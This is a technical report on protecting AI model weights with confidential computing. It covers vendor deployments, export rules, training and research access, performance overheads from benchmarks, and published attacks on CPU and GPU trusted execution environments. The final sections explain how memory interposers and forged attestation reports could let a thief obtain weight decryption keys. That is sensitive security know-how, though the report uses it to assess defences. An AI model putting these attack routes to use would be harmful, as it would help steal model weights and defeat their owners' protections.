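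Google also puts Gemini in customers' data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. The product appears to rely at least partly on NVIDIA's confidential computing mode (GPU-CC). In Google Cloud's announcement, an NVIDIA executive credits Blackwell and confidential computing with improving its privacy and security on eight-GPU B200 systems. The Paypers reports that the protection covers users' prompts and fine-tuning data, and that model owners can guard against unauthorised access or tampering.

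That makes weight protection part of the product's stated purpose, but it is unclear how much this protection depends on the GPU. Google may store the weights encrypted and release the key after checking both the CPU and the GPU, or it may rely mainly on locked-down servers and its contract with the customer. A government judging the risk of a stolen Gemini model would need Google to say which approach it uses and who controls the key.

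Google may soon be able to use its own chips in such places. Its confidential TPU system, the TPU 8tx, uses AMD processors as hosts, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. AMD's SEV technology checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU processes them. Like NVIDIA's design with a CVM, the 8tx depends on a CPU TEE.

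Google says select customers will be able to put the 8tx in their own data centres. TechRadar noted in November 2026 that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines, so developers should not yet count on using the two together.

NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal is another option for customers' sites. NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies the environment itself and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. The developer has more control over its software than with a confidential virtual machine, but also more software to secure, because a bug in an operating system that runs the whole machine can expose everything on it.

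Cohere is the only model builder that Sina (新浪网) connects with the bare-metal option, and Cohere only plans to add that option to Model Vault. NVIDIA cites Apple, SpaceXAI and Deepgram as examples of confidential computing in general, which doesn't show that any of the three uses bare metal.

### Foreign data centres and export rules

When a developer puts its model in another country, the local government may be able to order the data centre's staff to cooperate. OpenAI's security terms for partner countries therefore include controls on people as well as machines. OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models, and nobody may have access without its direct approval. It also evaluates the risks before each deployment of a new model.

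The terms mention "hardware-backed security" and strong cryptographic safeguards and link to OpenAI's 2024 proposal for trusted computing on accelerators, but they do not name confidential computing. Without such hardware, every administrator of the host has potential access to the weights, and OpenAI would have to approve and watch them all. A working TEE reduces the number of people OpenAI has to approve and watch, but they should still include technicians who can open the servers.

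elsiejang1 argues that US export programmes should take up the technology. Under Executive Order 14320, American companies can propose packages for export that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, along with measures to secure them. The order does not specify what security at the hardware level should look like. In a comment to the Department of Commerce in December 2025, elsiejang1 proposed considering accelerator-level confidential computing when officials evaluate the packages, weigh national security and promote technical standards abroad.

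The strongest reason to require confidential computing is that an American developer could verify from the United States what a foreign server was running, without having to trust the operator. A requirement would also encourage chip makers to add the feature, since they want to sell abroad.

However, there are good reasons to keep the requirement narrow. A package containing only open-weight models has no secret weights to protect. A rule that named one company's technology could exclude rival chips that have other adequate protections. Officials would also need a standard to judge against. elsiejang1 found that NIST's guidance on hardware-enabled security did not cover accelerators, and the worked example in its 2026 draft still runs the model on a CPU.

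More seriously, a foreign state that controls the building can attempt the physical attacks that commercial TEEs exclude from their threat models. A licence that treated attestation as sufficient could encourage companies to send models to places where they would not otherwise send them. A better licence would require attested hardware, independent control of the keys and physical inspections whenever restricted weights go abroad, and would keep the most dangerous models at home.

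Confidential computing could also complicate another aim of export policy. Governments want cloud companies to know who is using powerful chips and for what, but a TEE hides the work from the company that runs the server. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies its products' identity and location. NVIDIA is also applying new US remote-access rules worldwide. Knowing where a GPU is and who rents it doesn't require reading its memory, so these measures are compatible with confidential computing. A rule that required providers to inspect what customers run would be harder to reconcile with it.

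### Why training is harder to protect

Training uses far more machines than serving a finished model, and its output is the very thing the developer wants to protect.

A hypothetical training run with 10,000 GPUs in servers of eight would use 1,250 servers. If the CVM in each server checked every other server's attestation directly, 780,625 pairs would need checking. A central verifier could instead check each server and give it a short-lived certificate that the others accept. This would cut the number of checks to 1,250, but anyone who took over the verifier could admit a fake server, which would then receive data from the real ones. The servers also need encrypted connections because GPUs in different servers constantly exchange results. Racks of 72 GPUs would reduce the number of protected groups to 139, but the groups would still need attestation and encrypted connections between them.

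Training also produces checkpoints, saved copies that let the work resume after a failure. Any late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the final model. Checkpoints can be larger than the finished model because a common method stores three four-byte numbers for each weight: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the next adjustment. For a model with 500 billion weights, each checkpoint takes up six terabytes. Saving one every hour for 60 days produces 1,440 checkpoints, or about 8.6 petabytes if the developer deletes none.

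A TEE can encrypt each checkpoint before it reaches the disk, but the program that loads it next must be able to decrypt it. Engineers change the training code during a run, so the KMS must keep approving new measurements and withdrawing old ones. The developer should retire each version once its replacement has loaded the latest checkpoint, and keep a controlled way to roll back if the replacement fails.

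### Researchers who need to look inside

Some research requires access that can be blocked when a model is deployed. Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and the intermediate numbers it produces, and engineers may examine the same numbers to find out why training has gone wrong. This work would be impossible under RAND's condition for SL4, which allows code in the TEE to output only the model's response.

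Thiergart and colleagues allow training, fine-tuning and interpretability work inside their weight enclaves, but only with tested and signed code. The draft also requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models.

A developer could let researchers submit analysis programs and receive only small results. If each program may return 1,000 four-byte numbers, copying a terabyte of weights would take 250 million programs, and someone should notice that many. The limit has to apply to a whole team or project, because otherwise several researchers could each copy part of the model. It protects small secrets poorly, since a few thousand well-chosen numbers might reveal an important technique even though they contain almost none of the weights.

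Reviewing code before each experiment would slow the work, especially if AI systems are writing and running thousands of experiments. The draft keeps these experiments outside the weight enclaves, which suits those that use small models or otherwise don't need the protected weights. An AI system studying the company's best model would still need to run approved code inside the enclave.

### One building for each weight enclave

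Thiergart and colleagues also require each weight enclave to fit inside a single facility. Their wider SL5 network can connect several sites, with traffic passing through two encryption devices in series from different suppliers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. But if a transfer out of a weight enclave is too large for the enclave's bandwidth cap, staff have to carry the data on encrypted physical media.

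A bandwidth cap could rule out training one model across several data centres. If two sites train a model with a terabyte of weights and exchange a full set of gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, every ten seconds, each site has to send 100 gigabytes a second. A cap of one megabyte a second, one of the rates considered earlier, would be 100,000 times too slow.

A courier could easily carry a terabyte on a drive once a day. But if each training step took ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between deliveries, and the two copies of the model would diverge. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchanges for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, but they call this speculative. This kind of training might need fewer exchanges because much of the computing goes into the attempts.

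Encrypting the gradients is essential even when they are stored on a drive, because someone who has an old checkpoint and every later update can reconstruct the newer model by adding the updates to the checkpoint.

The developer could avoid long-distance links by building a data centre large enough for the whole run, if it can find the land and electricity. Otherwise it has to accept slower training or argue for relaxing the rule. Thiergart and colleagues list the security of such links against state attackers as an open question. Accelerators that encrypt their own traffic would strengthen the case for the links, but the draft sets its cap in case encryption and other protections fail, so a developer can't cite encryption alone as a reason to remove the cap.

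### Hardened training or training inside a TEE

A developer can protect a model before release in two main ways. It can train on ordinary accelerators in a heavily guarded, isolated cluster, encrypt the finished weights, and then destroy every plaintext copy. Or it can keep the weights inside TEEs from the beginning.

Hardened training works with existing tools and lets engineers debug freely, but it leaves the weights exposed to the host for the whole run, which may last months. A thief who copies a checkpoint in the last week gets a nearly finished model and keeps it even if the developer later destroys its own copies.

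Finding every copy is also difficult. Besides the checkpoints, there may be compressed versions and copies in backups, on test servers and on researchers' machines. The developer can make this easier by encrypting all the cluster's storage from the first day and keeping the keys in one KMS. Destroying those keys makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including any that engineers have forgotten. It doesn't affect copies saved outside the encrypted storage, and in a rented cluster the developer must rely on the provider for much of the evidence that no such copies exist.

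Training inside a TEE keeps the host from reading the weights at any stage, so there should be no plaintext copies outside the TEE to destroy. The developer still has to control the training code, since an approved program could save an unencrypted checkpoint. The developer also has to make attestation, encrypted links and recovery from failures work across thousands of chips.

There is much more public evidence for confidential inference than for confidential training at frontier scale. Cohere sells confidential inference, and NVIDIA documents protected groups of eight GPUs. VentureBeat describes the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack as the first rack-scale platform to provide confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and the links between GPUs, but even that rack is far smaller than a frontier training cluster. No developer has publicly demonstrated a frontier training run across thousands of accelerators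 in TEEs. According to elsiejang1, Hopper GPUs don't support confidential computing for large-scale training, and Blackwell is only beginning to address this.

For a large training run today, a hardened cluster with encrypted storage is more realistic than TEEs, as long as the developer is open about the risk from administrators and compromised hosts. Fine-tuning is a better place to start using TEEs. The developer already has encrypted weights, the job may fit on one eight-GPU server, and the code may stay unchanged for the few hours the job takes. Google is marketing the TPU 8tx partly for fine-tuning on private data, so a developer may soon be able to try this on more than one kind of chip.

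## Measuring the cost in speed and capacity

Confidential computing slows accelerators down, so a developer that adopts it has to buy more chips or serve fewer users. In 2026 benchmarks on the same type of GPU, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to almost 40%. The loss depends mostly on how often the work crosses an encrypted boundary, which software can change a great deal.

### Where the time goes

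Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, in 7.04 seconds with confidential mode and 7.03 seconds without it. The delays arise when the GPU exchanges data or commands with other chips.

Data copied between the CPU and GPU passes through the encrypted staging buffer. With confidential computing on, sustained copying to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes a second on the B300. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second on a B200 and found that extra CPU threads didn't help, because only about one core encrypted at a time. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes a second by running several processes, each with its own connection to the GPU.

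Small copies can slow serving more than large ones. Serving software normally starts the next step of an answer while the tokens from the previous step are still being copied to the CPU, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid found that this wait cut the throughput of Qwen3-8B, a small model, by 34% to 39% on one B200.

With confidential computing on, the CPU sends an encrypted command each time it starts a kernel on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per launch, compared with 3.45 with it off. They estimate that vLLM makes about 185 launches for each step of generation, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds. For Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at once, this delay lengthened a step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and cut throughput by a third. CUDA graphs reduce the overhead by recording many launches and replaying them with one command.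 In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Yin and Wang found a different main cause. They traced nearly all of a 26% loss on a B300 to small copies and found that launches didn't explain it. The two teams used different models and software, so a developer should measure the effects of both copies and launches on its own system.

**Links between GPUs.** In Asad and Grunseid's raw transfer tests, encrypting NVLink reduced bandwidth by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Links between servers may slow down more. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) put the limit between protected H100 servers at about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 normally, because data had to pass through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode still blocks the direct route on Blackwell,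 but they didn't measure the effect.

**Loading and swapping models.** At Yin and Wang's copying speeds, sending a terabyte of weights over a single connection would take 89 seconds with confidential mode on, compared with 18 seconds with it off. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but it matters much more for one that keeps switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped three models in and out of one H100 and got 45% to 70% more throughput with confidential mode off, which means that turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%.

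Poor loading software can slow model loading more than encryption does. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load the 59-gibibyte GPT-OSS-120B with vLLM's default method, and 8.4 seconds with their own. Both figures come from confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference, which they describe as a slowdown, measures their improvement to the loader.

### Why large models usually lose less

Much of the time that confidential mode adds to each step is fixed. If a step normally takes *t* milliseconds and confidential mode adds *c*, the share of throughput lost is *c* / (*t* + *c*). An extra 2.3 milliseconds reduces throughput by 34% when a step takes 4.5 milliseconds, but by only 4.4% when it takes 50. Larger models, larger batches and longer prompts all give the GPU more to do per step, so the fixed time takes up a smaller share. Weights that stay in GPU memory cross the slow connection only once.

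In early tests on Hopper GPUs, the performance loss was smaller for larger models. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a 6.9% loss for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H100 and no measurable loss for a 70-billion-parameter one. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, reported losses of 22% for a three-billion-parameter model and 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Such results may have encouraged the belief that the protection hardly affects performance.

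The share of speed lost depends on how much computing a model does per token, which can be small even in a big model. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. In Yin and Wang's tests on the B300, these models lost 25% to 28% of their speed, while dense models, which use all their weights, lost 13% to 14%. The fixed overhead also takes up a larger share of the time on faster chips. The same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on a B300. If a frontier model is split across GPUs, encrypting the links between them slows it further.

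### Two benchmarks from 2026

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested one H100 on Google Cloud for Mozilla's Anonym. They sent 10 requests a second to Mistral-7B and five a second to Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, confidential | Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B-A3B, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
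| Tokens per second, all requests | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |
| Average time to first token | 280 s | 341 s | 395 s | 504 s |

Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral and 17.5% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the confidential throughput instead of the ordinary throughput.

The time to first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%, but these figures are a poor guide to the delay on a server with spare capacity. The results imply that answers were about 1,000 tokens long, so the ordinary Mistral server was finishing about 1.5 requests a second while receiving 10. Most of those 280 seconds must have been spent in a queue. In a separate test with 32 Mistral requests always in progress, the median time to first token was 19% shorter in confidential mode. At the highest loads it was up to 6% longer.

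Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity. Another possible explanation is that Qwen has 30 billion weights but uses only about three billion for each token, so it does less computing per token than Mistral.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, used a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. In their main test, the server ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, for 32 users at once, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so splitting the model across more GPUs than necessary wasted far more capacity than encryption did.

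The loss depended heavily on the length of the answer. It rose to 14.4% with 256-token answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and a short answer leaves little time to spread out that overhead. The measured loss was zero with prompts of 32,000 tokens.

Software fixes made the largest difference on a single GPU. After Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting copies off the main thread, Qwen2.5-72B lost under 1% across a range of loads, though one combination of long prompts and answers still lost 6.5%. The 34% to 39% loss before the fixes came from the much smaller Qwen3-8B, so comparing the two results overstates the benefit of the fixes. However, the team also reports cutting the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching ordinary mode.

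Training slowed more than serving. Each training step for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 13% longer, or 24% longer with eight-bit arithmetic. The team's headline range of 10% to 13% omits the eight-bit result. These slowdowns are still much smaller than those in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), where training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and about three times as long after tuning.

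### NVIDIA's figure of up to 98%

NVIDIA advertises inference with confidential computing at up to 98% of normal performance. It tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a B300 server with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging about 96% of normal, and only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. NVIDIA lists time to first token among its measurements but leaves it out of the published table.

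NVIDIA's result is still much better than the one from the H100, and the test conditions suggest why:

| Condition | Wang and colleagues | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | One H100 | B300 server |
| Weights used per token | About 7 billion and 3 billion | About 17 billion |
| Serving software | Not named | SGLang with fixes for confidential mode |
| Load | Far above capacity in the main test | 4 to 256 simultaneous requests |
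| Throughput loss | 15.0% and 17.5% | 1.0% to 7.5% |

The software is probably the most important difference, because a similar fix helped Asad and Grunseid so much. Their results broadly support NVIDIA's figures for a well-tuned server. An untuned server may do worse. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reported throughput overheads of 35% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens.

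Future hardware may reduce the overhead. TDISP could remove the staging buffer, but *CVM-Store* (2026) describes it as not yet widely available. For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models", a claim buyers should test for themselves.

### How to run a fair test

A developer should run its own model, with its own typical prompts and answers, on one machine in both modes:

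1. **Keep everything else the same.** This includes the GPU, driver, serving software, batch sizes and encryption library. NVIDIA's Secure AI Operations Guide recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it encrypts faster.
2. **Restart between runs and repeat them.** Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss that turned out to be 2%, because earlier work had left the GPU in a bad state. Their single runs also varied by about two percentage points.
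3. **Increase the load until throughput stops rising.** GPT-OSS-120B lost only 1.1% in Yin and Wang's test at 1.19 requests a second, when the connection to the GPU was mostly idle. A light load can hide the cost.
4. **Report three results separately.** These are the time to first token at each load, the throughput at saturation, and the time from starting the server to answering the first request. The last should include attestation, which took Schambach and colleagues 1.16 seconds on a local test system.
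5. **Time the runs with an ordinary clock.** In confidential mode, CUDA's event timers can return negative durations.

The developer should also compare confidential and ordinary modes with each at its best settings. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, turning off a scheduling feature raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. An ordinary server was faster with the feature on, at 4,522, so a customer switching to confidential mode would lose 9%. Comparing the two with the feature off would put the loss at 1%, because the ordinary server ran at only 4,153 that way. NVIDIA ran its baseline without an SGLang option called symmetric memory. If that option would have made the ordinary server faster, NVIDIA's published loss is too low.

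### How many more GPUs a fleet needs

If confidential mode reduces each GPU's throughput by a fraction *L*, a developer would need 10,000 / (1 − *L*) GPUs to match the output of 10,000 GPUs running without it.

| Throughput loss | Total GPUs needed | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,204 | 204 |
| 3% | 10,309 | 309 |
| 10% | 11,111 | 1,111 |
| 39% | 16,393 | 6,393 |

A fleet of 10,000 GPUs that loses 10% of its speed needs more than 10% extra capacity, since 11,000 GPUs at 90% speed do the work of only 9,900. Wang and colleagues express the gap as the extra capacity needed, so their 17.7% means 1,770 more GPUs. They advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity for similar single-H100 services, then checking that amount with real traffic.

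With eight accelerators per server, making up for a 2% loss takes 26 more servers, and making up for a 10% loss takes 139. Fixing the software first could therefore save a developer far more than the engineering is likely to cost.

Asad and Grunseid say that confidential mode doesn't affect energy use, but their figures show this only for well-tuned systems. In the unpatched Qwen3-8B test, each GPU drew 543 watts in confidential mode instead of 687, because it spent more time idle. Throughput fell by a larger percentage than power did, so each token took about 29% more energy.

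The calculation also depends on the developer being able to use every GPU. Yin and Wang could divide a confidential B300 server only into groups of one, two, four or eight. A model that needs five GPUs would occupy eight and might leave three idle.

### Costs that benchmarks miss

Engineers lose some of their best tools for finding faults in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's guide, the GPU's firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which shows where a program spends its time. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* rules out profiling in any confidential mode. These restrictions are deliberate, as is the disabling of the performance counters. Engineers can still trace CPU activity and measure overall speed. To investigate further, they have to reproduce the fault on an unprotected GPU, preferably with dummy weights, but some faults may appear only in confidential mode.

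That probably slows the response to incidents too. An engineer can't simply copy the memory of a crashed server to see what went wrong, and someone has to approve the new measurement of an emergency fix before the server can load the weights. None of these benchmarks timed the repair of a live service, so the length of the delay is unknown. A developer could measure it by rehearsing the same failure in both modes.

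The evidence on engineering time is only slightly better. Yin and Wang's most effective patch was about 30 lines long, but they tried several others that barely helped, and a software fault on the host stopped them from testing all eight GPUs together. Asad and Grunseid had to build and test their own fixes because the standard serving programs didn't yet include them. Neither team says how many hours this took. A company that also runs TPUs or Trainium chips would have to do similar work for each.

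## How the protection can be broken or bypassed

Since 2025, researchers have broken the CPU side of confidential computing with hardware costing less than $1,000 and, on one older AMD processor, with software alone. A GPU in confidential mode relies on a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU, so these attacks put the weights at risk even if nobody breaks into the GPU. Attackers can also steal weights without breaking the trusted execution environment (TEE).

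### Tapping a server's memory

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Server CPUs encrypt what they write to these modules, but identical data at the same address produces identical ciphertext until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this as a major root cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail. If a program writes either "yes" or "no" to a fixed address, an observer without the key sees only two ciphertexts. Once the observer learns which one means "yes", they can read every later answer. Signing code often looks up values in a short table, so an observer who recognises the encrypted entries can work out the signing key.

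Intel's older SGX technology for PCs resisted such attacks because its ciphertext changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server version gave this up to encrypt a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

| Attack | Memory and protection attacked | Cost of equipment | What an attacker could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
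| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD CVM |

The cost figures come from KU Leuven, the university behind Battering RAM, from Chuang and colleagues, and from the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025). WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM also redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Start-up checks miss its interposer because the device behaves normally at first and turns malicious later "with just a flip of a switch", as its inventors told The Hacker News (2025).

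TEE.fail matters most for AI servers because it works on DDR5, the newer type of memory, and on TDX, one of the technologies that can host NVIDIA's confidential computing mode (GPU-CC). Its interposer watches only part of the server's memory, so the attacker must also control the host's operating system kernel, as a dishonest operator already does. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

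Listening to memory traffic is a poor way to read the weights themselves, and a short key that decrypts them is a much better target. Intel (2025) notes that WireTap builds its dictionary from low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and a block of weights holds eight two-byte numbers, which have far too many combinations to list.

### From one attestation key to the weights

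A thief who has copied a developer's encrypted weights from cloud storage could buy a second-hand Intel server, extract its attestation key, and use it to sign a false report. The report would describe the approved loader running in a TEE and include the thief's public key. Because the signature traces back to Intel and the measurement matches, the key management service (KMS) would encrypt the data key with the thief's public key.

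If the key management service (KMS) accepts an attestation report from any genuine Intel processor, guards at the developer's data centre make no difference, because the thief never has to enter it. Requiring current firmware doesn't help either, because Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

A policy that also requires evidence from the GPU may still fail. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own computer. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications, including a front end for a language model, without TEE protection. They didn't extract any key from the GPU. According to the article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the attack works because the GPU's report isn't tied to a particular virtual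 machine. A verifier that checks the CPU and GPU reports separately can't detect that they came from different computers.

Normally the CVM makes the connection, since it checks the GPU it is actually using. But if the CPU report is forged, there may be no genuine CVM to do the checking. NVIDIA could close this gap by having the GPU sign a value that identifies the CVM it serves, though a thief with a stolen CPU key could still lie about the CVM.

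Breaking into a genuine CVM is just as damaging. Gu and colleagues note that the CVM holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration. An intruder in the CVM can read the weights as they arrive or copy them back from GPU memory.

On AMD processors, the key that signs attestations isn't in main memory, so an interposer can't read it directly. Chuang and colleagues instead recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a CVM on a Zen 5 processor. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature didn't prevent this, because it stops a malicious hypervisor from seeing the CVM's encrypted memory but doesn't cover the memory bus. The private key that a loader uses to receive the data key might be exposed in the same way.

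Most of the real systems in the TEE.fail study were blockchain services, some of which let anyone join with their own machine. A frontier developer can be much stricter about which machines it accepts.

### Testing the argument that physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel said it wouldn't issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It cited its 2021 paper, which had already described the limits of this encryption. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) kept its position and confirmed that the research also applied to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation.

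An integrity mode on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but Intel doesn't claim that it stops an attacker who only observes memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing chips, so replacing the encryption will take new hardware.

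The exclusion is a fair description of the product, and both companies published it before the attacks. Most cloud customers are unlikely to read *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Socket Platforms* (2021), but AMD's main description of SEV-SNP states the same limit. Months before TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explained that users therefore have to trust the place where their CVM runs.

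NVIDIA's threat model lists a device that records traffic on the CPU's memory connection among the basic physical attacks that GPU-CC should stop. But the CPU has to protect that connection, and Intel and AMD exclude this attack from their own threat models, so a developer that read only NVIDIA's document would expect protection that the CPU makers don't offer.

The exclusion can't be justified on grounds of risk at SL4. RAND's SL4 attacker has a budget of up to $10 million, and a $1,000 interposer costs 0.01% of that. Even at $170,000, the older estimate that Chuang and colleagues set out to disprove, such equipment would cost less than 2% of the budget. The fall in price matters more at SL3, where the attacker may be a single disgruntled employee.

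The remaining barrier is getting physical access to the machine. A technician replacing a faulty memory module has a good reason to open a server, and RAND assumes that an SL4 attacker can bribe a technician. An SL5 attacker could also tamper with the server before delivery, or extract its attestation key and send the server on unchanged.

For SL4, RAND requires the TEE itself to protect against physical attacks. CVMs on the Intel and AMD servers in these studies don't meet this requirement, and neither does a GPU that depends on such a CVM. Locked racks, cameras and rules against working alone can greatly reduce the risk, but that protection comes from the site's physical security rather than the TEE. RAND also wants four security layers that each hold when the others fail. If the TEE fails whenever an intruder gets past the physical security, the two count as one layer against this attack.

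An accelerator that receives its key directly, as in the SL5 draft, would avoid the CPU's weakness but would need its own physical protection. NVIDIA's GPUs have only some of that protection. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted NVLink traffic of an eight-GPU Hopper server. It adds that analysers able to capture this traffic are probably hard to get because NVLink is proprietary. That would deter a hobbyist but not an intelligence agency, which could build its own analyser.

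Reading the GPU's memory chips would be harder still. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe them carries a high chance of destroying the chip, though a well-funded attacker could practise on GPUs it had bought. Wang and colleagues surveyed accelerator TEEs and found that many research designs also lack memory encryption, so they can't withstand physical threats.

### Proving where a server is

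Until the hardware changes, the KMS should release keys only to particular machines in places the developer trusts. Ordinary attestation can't enforce this because it proves what is running but not who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* therefore treats custody as needing separate evidence.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor provides that evidence using an identifier unique to each CPU:

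1. The organisation that runs the server reads the identifier from data that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. The verifier carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the certificate.

A thief who extracts a key from a server at home can't pass this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which isn't on the organisation's list. Sakurai's prototype added about five milliseconds to verification on a TDX machine. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

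| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider, with a key that AMD certifies | SEV-SNP only, and meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype, and only as good as that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre's operator, through a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent | Adds another component to trust, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
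| Proof of Cloud | An alliance that votes on additions to a shared register | Costly checks for each machine |

*Mind the Gap*, a post on the data-centre scheme, describes it as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the operator. Confidential computing is supposed to free the developer from trusting the operator, but all these remedies rely on proof of location, which requires trust in the operator's locks and staff. At a customer's site, the developer or someone it appoints, rather than the customer, should inspect the server and issue the certificate.

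These schemes also don't cover an attestation key stolen from a machine on the approved list. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers, but a bribed technician could do so. After stealing a key in one visit, the technician could forge reports under an approved identifier from anywhere. The developer can make the stolen key less useful by accepting key requests only over a private connection from the expected building, and by investigating when one identifier appears twice. It should also reset each new server's attestation secrets on arrival, where the chip allows this, in case someone copied them in transit.

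### Attackers who control the host's software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software and no physical access. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to change its firmware, which a server's remote management controller can provide.

AMD's design derives a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing the root secret repeatedly. Hashing version 3's secret gives version 2's, and hashing that gives version 1's. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so an intruder who breaks version 1 can't sign as version 3. But anyone who has the root secret can sign as any version, including ones AMD hasn't released.

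Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw in code that AMD fixed permanently into the chip, then a missing restriction on writing to the chip's fuses. One of their two methods restarts the server once for each of the secret's 256 bits, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes a restart. A data centre should notice this, but a thief working on a second-hand server could do it undetected.

AMD acknowledged the first flaw and published a security notice in May 2026. For the second, it replied that one of its experts saw no need to act because the attack depends on a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That reply is unconvincing because an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old, vulnerable firmware, and a later update can't protect a root secret that has already leaked.

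A developer should therefore remove Milan processors from its key-release policy. A list of approved machines would stop a thief with a private Milan server, but not a hacker who takes over a server on the list. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their work isn't evidence that later EPYC generations have the same flaw.

AMD has been able to repair many other software flaws. Shen and Qin's survey of attacks on AMD's protection includes several kinds:

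- **Malicious interrupts.** In Heckler and WeSee, the hypervisor sends the CVM signals that its operating system handles unsafely.
- **Processor faults.** CacheWarp and StackWarp corrupt a running CVM through errors in how the CPU carries out certain operations.
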